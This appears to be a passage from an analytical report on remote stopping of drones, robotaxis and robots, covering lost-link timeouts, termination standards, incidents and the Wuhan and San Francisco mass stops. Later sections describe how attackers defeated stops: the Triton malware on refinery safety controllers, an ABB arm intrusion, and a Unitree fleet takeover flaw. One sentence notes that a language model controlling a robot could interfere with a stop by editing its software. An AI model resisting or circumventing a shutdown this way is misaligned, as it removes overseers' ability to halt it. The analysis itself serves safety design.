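| 1 second | 15 m | about 215 |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | about 46 |
| 3 seconds | 45 m | 10 |
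| 5 seconds | 75 m | about 0.5 |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | about 0.0002 |

Lengthening the timeout from 3 seconds to 5 removes about 95% of the needless stops but lets the machine travel 30 metres farther after losing contact. Outages on real links can last much longer. A drone behind a hill may lose contact for minutes, and no reasonable timeout avoids those stops.

How much a needless stop matters depends on what a drone does when no signal arrives. Ten drones an hour pausing to hover is a nuisance, but if they cut their motors instead, the operator would lose more than 200 of its 1,000 drones on the first day.

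PX4 reacts in two stages when the pilot's control signal disappears. The drone first keeps following the last stick position until a timer runs out, so the manual advises keeping that timer short. It then hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings, while a second timer runs. This timer can be longer because the drone stays in the same area. If contact has not returned by the end, the drone flies home, lands or takes another action the user has chosen. Users can also turn this reaction off for automatic missions, so that the drone continues without the signal.

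Large aircraft often wait much longer. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, tested three procedures that operators already used. In one the aircraft turned back after one minute, in another it turned back after eight minutes, and in the third it kept to its planned route. At the simulated cruising speed of 110 knots, an aircraft covers about 3.4 kilometres in one minute and 27 kilometres in eight.

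Twelve retired air traffic controllers handled a simulated busy sector near Los Angeles while one uncrewed aircraft lost its control link. None of the lost-link procedures tested made a statistically significant difference to how often aircraft came too close together, to the flow of traffic or to the controllers' workload. With only twelve participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The simulated aircraft also always followed its procedure, and its pilot called the controller to report the problem. The result therefore suggests that controllers can cope with a lost link if the aircraft behaves predictably, even when it flies on. Fern and colleagues noted that the procedures were not standardised and that real aircraft had not always followed them.

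### A second receiver that can only end the flight

An independent flight-termination system is the aviation version of the hard-wired stop. *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), treats it as an emergency measure. If a drone strays, the operator first tries to bring it back, and ends the flight only if that fails. Ending the flight is meant to make the drone crash inside a buffer zone around its permitted area.

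The guidance separates the termination system from the equipment that normally steers the drone. The termination signal has its own receiver on the drone, trigger unit on the ground and frequency band. If the system triggers automatically when the drone crosses a boundary, it must not get the drone's position from the steering equipment. The two systems may share a power supply, because a drone that loses power comes down anyway. The pilot should be able to see whether the termination system is available, and must check it before the first flight of the day at each site.

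For lower-risk operations, EASA assumes that a drone leaves its permitted area less than once in 1,000 flight hours and that the termination system fails less than once in 100 times. The chance that a drone gets past the buffer zone is then below

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

This multiplication is valid only if the fault that sends the drone astray does not also disable the termination system, which is why EASA insists on separation. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, could have up to ten escapes a year and still meet the target.

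American test ranges demand more in their 2025 standard, *FTS Commonality*, which requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. To prove that by trials alone, a manufacturer would need almost 3,000 successes in a row, so the standard accepts compliance with its rules on design and testing instead. Nobody can reverse termination once it starts, and on aircraft with an autopilot, the normal control link must not be able to override the termination system.

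The standard also lets designers have the termination receiver end the flight if it does not detect the expected tone or message for a set time. One faulty receiver could then destroy a healthy aircraft, so designers may connect two receivers so that neither acts on a lost signal until both have lost it. The aircraft's owner has to accept the remaining risk of a needless termination, which is easier over an empty test range than over a town. The standard also calls for a plug or jumper that permanently deactivates this function. That is sensible for an aircraft that doesn't need the function, but it also makes the function easy to disable for anyone with access to the aircraft.

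Distance also limits these systems. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) explains that their transmitters need a direct line of sight, and the council looked for other ways to recover drones beyond the horizon. An autonomous termination unit avoids this problem by ending the flight itself when the aircraft breaks preset limits. The 2025 standard allows such a unit to replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

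A shutdown system that is independent of the autopilot can still obey a forged order. A European draft standard on ending drone flights does not cover IT security, according to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, so a system could meet the standard without checking who sent the signal.

### Four aircraft that lost contact

On 13 May 2009, a US Air Force Predator supporting the war in Afghanistan lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the crew. The crew could not restore the link, and the aircraft never returned to base. Searchers found no crash site. Investigators ruled out weather, icing, crew performance, fuel starvation and maintenance but could not determine the cause, according to the Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

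An aircraft that checks only for heartbeat messages from the ground will not detect that its own reports have stopped arriving. For the aircraft to detect a failure in either direction, the ground station has to acknowledge the aircraft's reports or stop transmitting when it no longer receives them.

Four months later, on 13 September 2009, a crew lost control of an armed Reaper, a larger aircraft, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) reported that a manned aircraft had brought it down in a remote area. It gave no cause for the loss of control and said the incident would be investigated. According to leaked Pentagon documents summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), repeated attempts to regain control failed,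 and an F-15E fighter destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile as the drone headed for Tajikistan. The controller regained control at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

The Air Force could stop this aircraft because a fighter was close enough to catch it. Interception works for a single aircraft worth millions of dollars, but no operator could intercept 1,000 delivery drones that stopped responding at once.

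On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. Its programmed lost-link procedure should have brought it straight back to the airfield, but it flew 23 miles north and northwest into restricted airspace near Washington, as a Navy captain confirmed in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy blamed a software anomaly that allowed the helicopter not to follow this procedure, restricted the type's operations and developed a correction. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* mentions no reported conflicts with other aircraft.

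The helicopter's designers had planned for a loss of contact, but their plan depended on the software. An independent termination system with a loss-of-link timer could have ended the flight much sooner, but only by crashing the 3,150-pound helicopter. The Navy recovered the helicopter undamaged only because the second ground station worked.

The most instructive case is a Reaper that crashed at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023, because its lost-link logic worked as designed. When the link is lost near the ground, the logic applies full power and makes the aircraft climb away. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the following sequence.

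| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Reaper lands normally, and the pilot sets the throttle to idle |
| 3 | The link from the ground fails, and the aircraft applies full power |
| 12 | It lifts off again |
| 18 | The link returns, and the engine drops to idle to match the pilot's lever |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot applies full throttle and pitches the nose up steeply, which worsens the stall |
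| 33 | It hits the runway |

Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million. The board attributed the accident to the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out the procedure for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The pilot should have pushed the throttle forward to match the aircraft's own setting, or switched off the ground transmitter, and the second crew member should have checked the settings. The board also found that poor conditions for the data link, a warning that the crew overlooked, and the pilot's excessive reaction to the stall contributed to the accident. Tests found a damaged antenna cable on the aircraft and faults in the ground equipment, but the manufacturer could not determine how the link had come back.

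The crew could therefore have prevented the crash by keeping the link broken. A wireless emergency stop requires a deliberate restart after contact returns, but the Reaper gave control back to the crew immediately, while a control lever was in the wrong position. The board did not list this design among the causes, but it seems to be a weakness. An aircraft cannot stop and wait for its pilot, but it could keep flying itself until the pilot's settings matched its own.

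These four cases are weak evidence of how often lost-link procedures fail, since an aircraft that loses contact and flies home as planned rarely makes the news. They do show that detecting lost contact is the easier part of the design. In the two cases with a known cause, the problem came from what the aircraft did after losing contact or from the return of the signal.

### Drones that carry on without a link

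In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation. A drone that turns back or lands when it loses its link is easy to defeat there, because the defender only has to jam the link. Developers have responded by letting the drone finish its attack on its own, in some cases with the portable autonomy modules already described. *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes software that takes over when contact is lost and continues the programmed task.

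Russia has probably gone further with a drone called the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted V2Us and found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to recognise objects and make decisions on board. V2Us have flown through jamming, selected targets independently and coordinated in groups using visual markings. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, and that it continues to use the drone despite civilian casualties.

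The missing parts are better evidence of autonomy than the drone's behaviour, because observers can easily mistake a skilled pilot for an autonomous system. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that footage of another Russian drone, the Lancet, looked more like human control than the autonomous final approach that reports had suggested. Without a receiver, a drone cannot receive a stop order from anyone, including the army that launched it. Only limits set before launch, such as a timer or a boundary, could stop it.

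By the second half of 2026, onboard guidance had spread beyond a few experimental drones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is an expendable American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres.

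These figures do not show how many Hornets were out of contact when they struck. A Russian security source quoted in the same article said most Ukrainian drones follow pre-programmed routes, while some, especially those sent against the most valuable targets, stay under active control. A drone on a fixed route may be just as hard to recall as one that picks its own target, so the difference between them matters more for the laws of war than for remote shutdown.

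Russia has made similar progress. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the long-range Geran drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack a target without an operator.

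Jamming does not always push armies away from human control. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. These make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). As long as the cable holds, the operator can break off the attack. But the cable's length limits how far the drone can fly, so a drone that has to travel 200 kilometres needs another solution to jamming.

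Armies also have their own reasons to keep some control. One expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians, and that operators would still be needed in the medium term.

### What a heartbeat guarantees, and who would remove it

With a heartbeat, every machine whose receiver, timer and stopping device still work as designed will start a chosen response within a set time of losing the signal. As with an expiring permission, the operator can trigger the response on 1,000 machines by switching off the transmitter, and jamming cannot prevent it. An attacker who wants the machines to keep running has to forge the heartbeat, which is difficult if the messages are signed and numbered.

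The guarantee applies only when the heartbeat stops arriving. If the link works but the software misbehaves, the heartbeat continues and the machine keeps moving until somebody decides to act. Even when the heartbeat is lost, the machine may not stop. An aircraft, for example, may fly home or continue its mission. If the timer is part of the control software, as on PX4, an update can remove it from every drone that installs the update.

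The engineers are therefore right that designers can make a machine stop when it loses its heartbeat signal. But the sceptics are right that this safeguard lasts only while whoever holds the machine wants it, which depends on how much a needless stop would harm them. An army under heavy jamming has the strongest reason to remove this safeguard, since the enemy can defeat every attack by blocking the signal. A thief also has a reason to remove it if losing the signal would stop a stolen machine. The owner of a test range has a reason to keep it, because a drone that escapes could hurt people outside the range and end the testing.

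Commercial operators are in between. A delivery company needs permission to fly, so it has little reason to remove the heartbeat, but ten needless landings an hour give it a good reason to lengthen the timeout. A drone that waits a minute instead of three seconds would still pass an inspection that checks only for a heartbeat, but at 15 metres per second it would fly 900 metres before reacting.

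## Whether machines are safe once they have stopped

A driverless car can be dangerous because it has stopped, for instance in the middle lane of an elevated road at night, whereas a drone that reacts late to a lost link is dangerous because it keeps moving. Fleet operators therefore have to find somewhere for each car to stop, as well as cut its power. Machine-safety engineers usually treat removing power as enough, and on most factory machines it is. Critics of the remote off switch argue that an intruder would want to fill a city with stationary cars.

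### What counts as a safe state

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition as a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a self-driving car cannot continue its trip. Depending on what has failed, the car may reach this condition by stopping in its own lane, leaving traffic or driving back to its depot.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the concept of a minimal risk condition, so that some stops would no longer qualify. Whether a stop qualifies affects how regulators classify a car, because a level 4 car on the SAE scale must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help in an active lane where a human driver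 would not stop.

Other machines have safe states of their own.

| Machine | Safe state | What it needs to get there | If all power goes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | Still, with motors off and brakes closed | Working brakes | It stops inside its cell, but may pin a person or a load |
| Hovering drone | On the ground, away from people | Flight control, energy and a clear landing place | It falls |
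| Car in a traffic lane | Parked out of traffic | Steering, brakes, sensors and a free space | It halts where other vehicles may hit it |
| Humanoid | Sitting, kneeling or lying down | Control of its balance for a few more seconds | It topples |

A robot arm can stay safely stopped for years, but a hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs low. If an operator orders 1,000 drones to hover, they will all need places to land at about the same time. The safety of a stopped car depends on where it is and how other people drive. It may do no harm on a side street at night, but could cause a fatal crash on a motorway.

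### Robots that need power to stand

If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A humanoid that loses power would probably fold at the joints and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone.

None of the stop categories perfectly suits a robot that must balance to stay upright. Category 0 cuts the power, so the robot falls. Category 2 keeps the robot standing, but it relies on the control system, whose failure may be the reason for the stop. Category 1 looks like the best compromise because the robot sits down under control, and a timer then cuts the power whether or not it has finished. If the fault is in the balancing software, the robot may still fall, so people need to keep their distance.

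Designers have no international standard that settles this. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not cover factories. ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill the gap, would apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", in ISO's words. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance.

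In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting its members on it. Members have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish the standard. According to ISO's public summary, the standard will cover all significant hazards, including foreseeable misuse, but the summary does not specify how a balancing robot should stop. A second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the first part as a European standard.

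Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. It also leaves out homes, streets and shops, so it would not cover a humanoid that falls on a customer in a shop.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

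Waymo saw no notable problem for the first few hours. It told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests for confirmation began to rise well above the usual level at about 5 p.m., and that some cars stood at dark junctions until someone answered (Waymo, 2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It ordered cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

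The stop order did not clear the streets at once. City records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m. These figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The city believes its staff recorded only some of the incidents, because they were busy with the emergency.

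A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told the company to keep its cars out of the area. A third car held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes.

Some official accounts exaggerate the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo's filing shows that this figure counts stops rather than cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area and together made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals. Waymo added that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 required someone to fetch the car. SFCTA gives 63 as a minimum, so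 the two sources agree on that number. Those 63 include cars that had parked out of the way.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo told the publication that the "sheer scale of the outage" had kept cars stationary while they confirmed the state of the junctions. It later told the commission that the combination of circumstances had been a new challenge.

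Koopman's argument is stronger. San Francisco has prepared for years for a major earthquake, which would put out far more lights. The city had also struggled to reach Waymo on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called its emergency hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. But Waymo's explanation helps to identify the mistake. The company introduced the confirmation requests when it had few cars, and they worked in smaller outages. It kept them as the fleet grew, without making sure that its helpers could handle a citywide blackout.

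### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, in central China, began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. According to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, and local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into fast traffic.

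One passenger's car stopped on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. He told a Chinese newspaper that the emergency button was useless and that calls through the car's screen kept getting cut off. After almost two hours, the car drove itself to the edge of the road, HK01 (2026) reports. If his account is right, at least one car either kept the ability to leave the traffic lane after it stopped or later regained it.

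The police said that passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the preliminary explanation was a "system failure". An industry insider later suggested to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that something unexpected had triggered a built-in safety check. According to a July article on the Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026), the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform.

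A third explanation is that Baidu's own engineers stopped the cars. Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the engineers had sent a command to stop and collect data, and puts the number of cars at around 200. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews (2026), crediting Nikkei Asia and Reuters, presents this as the investigation's preliminary conclusion and adds that the engineers acted without authorisation. It expected a final report by the end of May.

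No official finding has confirmed any of these explanations. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its conclusions. By July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September, after the taxis had returned to some outer districts, FintecDaily (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained what went wrong.

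The stop succeeded under either explanation. If the cars lost their link, they stopped as a heartbeat system is supposed to make them do. If engineers sent the order, a remote disable reached and stopped at least 100 cars. Yet press reports describe several rear-end collisions.

China's industry ministry told local authorities on 14 April to inspect their road-test programmes, according to AsiaOne's *China orders safety checks on smart vehicle road tests after robotaxi incident*. Regulators also suspended new robotaxi permits, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (Bloomberg, via The Star, 2026). Companies could keep running their existing cars, but Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan. Authorities began issuing permits again in July, after an industry-wide review.

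### How cautious cars overload a shared service

A single car that waits for help at a dark junction is behaving sensibly, but hundreds doing so at once cause problems because they share the same helpers, roads and tow crews. These problems can arise without a fault in any car, so the reliability of a single car doesn't predict them.

Suppose an operator has 800 cars and 20 remote helpers, each of whom needs 30 seconds to answer a request. The helpers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every 80 minutes on average, so about 10 requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly have to wait. In a blackout, each moving car asks once every 16 minutes. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, more than the helpers can answer.

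The queue then grows, but not forever, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. It levels off when the cars still moving produce exactly 40 requests a minute:

moving cars ÷ 16 = 40, so 640 cars are moving and 160 are standing still.

With 160 cars in the queue and 40 answers a minute, each car stands for about four minutes.

| Situation | Answers possible per minute | Cars standing still | Time each one stands |
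|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 20 helpers | 40 | about 5 | about 30 seconds |
| Blackout, 20 helpers | 40 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 helpers, each answer takes a minute | 20 | 480 | 24 minutes |
| Blackout, 30 helpers | 60 | about 25 | just over 30 seconds |

Traffic jams can move the operator from the second row to the third. If junctions fill up, helpers take longer to judge each one, and doubling the time per answer triples the number of stranded cars. Ten more helpers would have prevented nearly all of this. But on a normal day only about five of the 20 helpers are busy at any moment, so an operator watching its costs has little reason to employ 30.

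Waymo representatives told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Smith suspects that the sector also manages its queues of requests badly. He noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so assistants may have to free certain cars first. A system that treats each request separately cannot work out the right order.

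Stopped cars also have to wait for tow crews. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, they clear 20 cars an hour, and 63 retrievals take more than three hours. In a larger blackout, the crews would also be stuck in traffic.

### Why an operator may hesitate

An operator who expects a mass stop to cause harm has a good reason to delay it. Let H be the harm that the cars will do if a suspected danger is real and they keep driving, C the harm of stopping them all, and p the probability that the danger is real. Stopping reduces the expected harm only if

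p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

If stopping the fleet does a hundredth as much harm as the danger itself, the operator should give the order once the probability of danger is just over 1%. If it does a fifth as much harm, the operator should wait until the probability passes 20%, and by then several people may have been hurt. Stopping a robot arm does almost no harm, so a worker can press the button at the slightest doubt. Making a fleet's stop command faster or harder to forge does not reduce the harm of stopping, so operators may still be too afraid to use it.

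In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. This is only a mild example of hesitation, since Waymo held back for its passengers' sake and there is no evidence that it feared blocking the streets.

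California requires a company to direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes. This rule removes some of this discretion, but it doesn't ensure that the cars have somewhere to go.

### Stopping in stages, pulling over first and limiting the fleet

Staggering a stop gives the cars time to park. If 20 cars a minute can find a place, parking all 800 takes 40 minutes, and each car drives an average of 20 minutes longer than if all of them stopped at once. That adds about 267 hours of driving across the fleet. If the defect causes one crash in 10,000 hours of driving, the delay adds about 0.03 crashes, probably much less harm than 800 cars stopping in traffic would cause. If the defect causes one crash in 10 hours, the delay adds about 27 crashes, and the operator should stop every car immediately.

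Staggering therefore suits rare faults and is useless against an attacker who has taken over the fleet. It also catches mistakes. If Baidu's engineers did order the Wuhan cars to stop, trying the order on five cars first would have shown them the problem before they sent it to a hundred.

Pulling over before stopping is the most useful remedy, if the car can do it without help. A car that needs remote approval to leave its lane has to wait in the same queue as the others. According to ifeng.com, China has drafted a mandatory national standard that would require a car to cope using its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional blackout, so that cars don't need to request help at each dark signal, as its product director Chinmay Jain explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December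 power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests. These changes should prevent a repeat of the same event, but a flood or an earthquake would put the cars in situations they have not encountered before.

Pulling over may depend on the same driving software that is at fault, so a manufacturer can fit a second, simpler driving computer to do it. This would help if the main computer failed, but the vehicle would still have nowhere to pull over on a street with no free space or a bridge without a shoulder.

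Limits on fleet size directly limit the demand on shared resources. In the queue example, 20 helpers could keep up with at most 640 cars in a blackout. The operator could either remove 160 cars or hire a few more helpers. A required ratio of helpers to cars would allow either option, so a fixed cap is a cruder tool. China's suspension of permits acted as a temporary cap by preventing companies from adding driverless cars, but it did not shrink existing fleets outside Wuhan.

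San Francisco has asked that companies' duties grow with the size of their fleets and the areas they serve. It wants companies to write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in exercises, including some on the road. A road exercise could measure how long a few hundred cars take to leave a district, and an official would need that figure before ordering a larger stop. The city also needs to know the ratio of helpers to cars and how long stalled cars blocked traffic in December. Waymo's representatives declined to disclose either figure at the March hearing.

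## Whether altered or copied software can defeat the stop on many machines

Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan caused trouble by stopping, but an attacker who alters a machine's control software may want it to ignore the order to stop. Machine-safety engineers say that software cannot hold a relay closed if it has no connection to the relay. Sceptics answer that many machines have no such relay, and that an alteration that works on one robot will work on every other robot with the same software. Which side is right depends on how much of a machine altered software can control and how easily it can spread to other machines.

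### A robot arm with a wired stop

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues in Milan attacked an ABB factory robot arm to test how far an intruder could reach, as described in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. The arm works inside a cage. Its main computer plans the movements, and a second computer drives the motors. The operator programs the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld unit with a screen and a joystick. A separate safety board, built mostly from simple circuits and relays, stops the robot in dangerous conditions. Users cannot reprogram this board, and a wire connects it to the emergency stop button on the pendant.

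The researchers took complete control of the main computer and the pendant over the network, without a valid password. Halving one control setting made the arm stray from its programmed line by up to about 2 millimetres, enough to ruin some workpieces. They also changed the pendant's display to show the motors as off when they were on. They did not run any test that might break the arm, but a technician who normally operates it reviewed the altered settings and confirmed that they would be destructive.

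None of this disabled the wired emergency stop. Quarta and colleagues point out that an operator who notices strange behaviour can still halt a robot that has an electromechanical stop. But if the false display convinces a worker that the motors are off, the worker has no reason to press the button and may walk into the cage.

Other robots of that period relied more on software. Some manufacturers had programmed the emergency stop in software, and some sold wireless pendants, so an intruder might block a stop or trigger one. ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, used software to switch between manual and automatic operation. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but based on its code, they thought an intruder could change the mode without the operator's consent.

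ABB has since patched or mitigated all the flaws the team reported. In 2017 no safety standard for industrial robots explicitly covered cyberattacks, but the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 and the EU's Machinery Regulation both do. Older arms may still be vulnerable, because industrial robots stay in service for a long time and their owners often put off updates.

### A refinery whose safety controllers ran altered code

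In the same year, attackers altered the devices that were supposed to carry out the stop. Safety controllers in refineries and chemical plants monitor a process separately from the main control system and shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. A refinery in Saudi Arabia had Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers on its burners and sulphur recovery. A failure there could have caused explosions or released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

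The malicious software, now known as Triton, changed the controllers' built-in program in memory and let the attackers run their own code, as CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, explains. Triton was meant to keep the safety system from working while everything looked normal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The department charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute.

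The attackers entered the company's office network in May 2017 and eventually reached a workstation connected to the safety controllers. Some controllers accepted new code only after somebody turned a physical key to the "program" position. Others were already in that position, and the attackers installed Triton on one of them. Within minutes, that controller's safety checks detected the intrusion and shut down the refinery. Several weeks later the attackers tried again with an improved version, which copied itself to other controllers within hours before a safety check caused a second emergency shutdown.

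The refinery stopped safely both times, which is good evidence for controllers that shut a process down when they detect something wrong. But the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly the controllers detected to bugs in Triton, so a better version might have remained hidden until the plant needed its safety system. The key switch was a hardware barrier only on controllers where somebody had turned it back.

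Schneider Electric released a version that fixed the weakness in June 2018, ten months after the second attack. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that attackers could design similar attacks on other manufacturers' safety systems.

The arm and the refinery show that a stop is only as independent as the least independent part that carries it out. On the ABB arm, the button, the wire and the relays all worked without the main computer. At the refinery, the safety controllers were separate from the main control system, but the attackers could reach and reprogram them over a network. Better sensors or valves would not have made up for that. Similarly, a language model controlling a robot could interfere with a stop if it could edit the program that handles the order, but it could not edit a relay.

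### Where a humanoid's stop order goes

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) traced, part by part, how a humanoid robot is stopped. They built a small work cell around a G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid from Unitree. A light curtain detects anyone who reaches or walks into the cell, and a certified safety controller decides when to stop the robot.

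In the Siemens design for ordinary machines that the team used for comparison, the controller then opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power. Together they fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours. The G1 cell has no contactors, because a walking robot that lost power would fall. Instead, the stop order goes by radio to a program on the robot's own computer, and that program tells the balancing software to halt the robot and keep it standing. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which covers work on the same model, also treats the emergency stop as a program that has to keep the robot balanced.

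Ding and colleagues interrupted the link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These twelve successes are encouraging evidence about lost links but little evidence about altered software, since the robot's software was sound in every trial. Ding and colleagues do not claim a safety rating for the complete system. The robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware, and nobody has established how often its balancing software fails dangerously.

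Security researchers have since shown that an intruder can take over the computer that controls the G1's walking, which SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) calls the "Locomotion PC". In the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop order runs alongside the balancing software. An intruder with full control of both could therefore make the robot ignore the order, however good the light curtain and the safety controller are. This conclusion is based on the cell's layout rather than a test.

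The answer is less certain for a G1 operated with its ordinary radio remote. The emergency stop is a combination of buttons that puts the robot into a "damping mode", in which it slowly falls to the ground, according to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from the German distributor MYBOTSHOP. *Go1 Edu*, a guide to one of Unitree's earlier robot dogs, calls the same combination a "soft emergency stop" and equates it with one of the robot's software modes. However, the stop still works in the G1's debug mode, according to *G1 developer remote control*, an unofficial copy of Unitree's instructions. The stop may therefore bypass the usual walking program but still run on the same computer.

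It remains unclear which computer receives the remote's signal. A laboratory could find out by hanging a G1 in a harness, replacing the software on its locomotion computer and pressing the stop buttons.

A person can also remove the G1's battery, which cuts the power whatever the software does. But this takes both hands, and the person has to get close to a robot that may be moving and will fall when it loses power.

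### One flaw in four models

Altered software is a bigger problem when the same attack works on many robots. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects Unitree's robots to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. The flaw affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. All four use software derived from one codebase, according to the official record of the flaw, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

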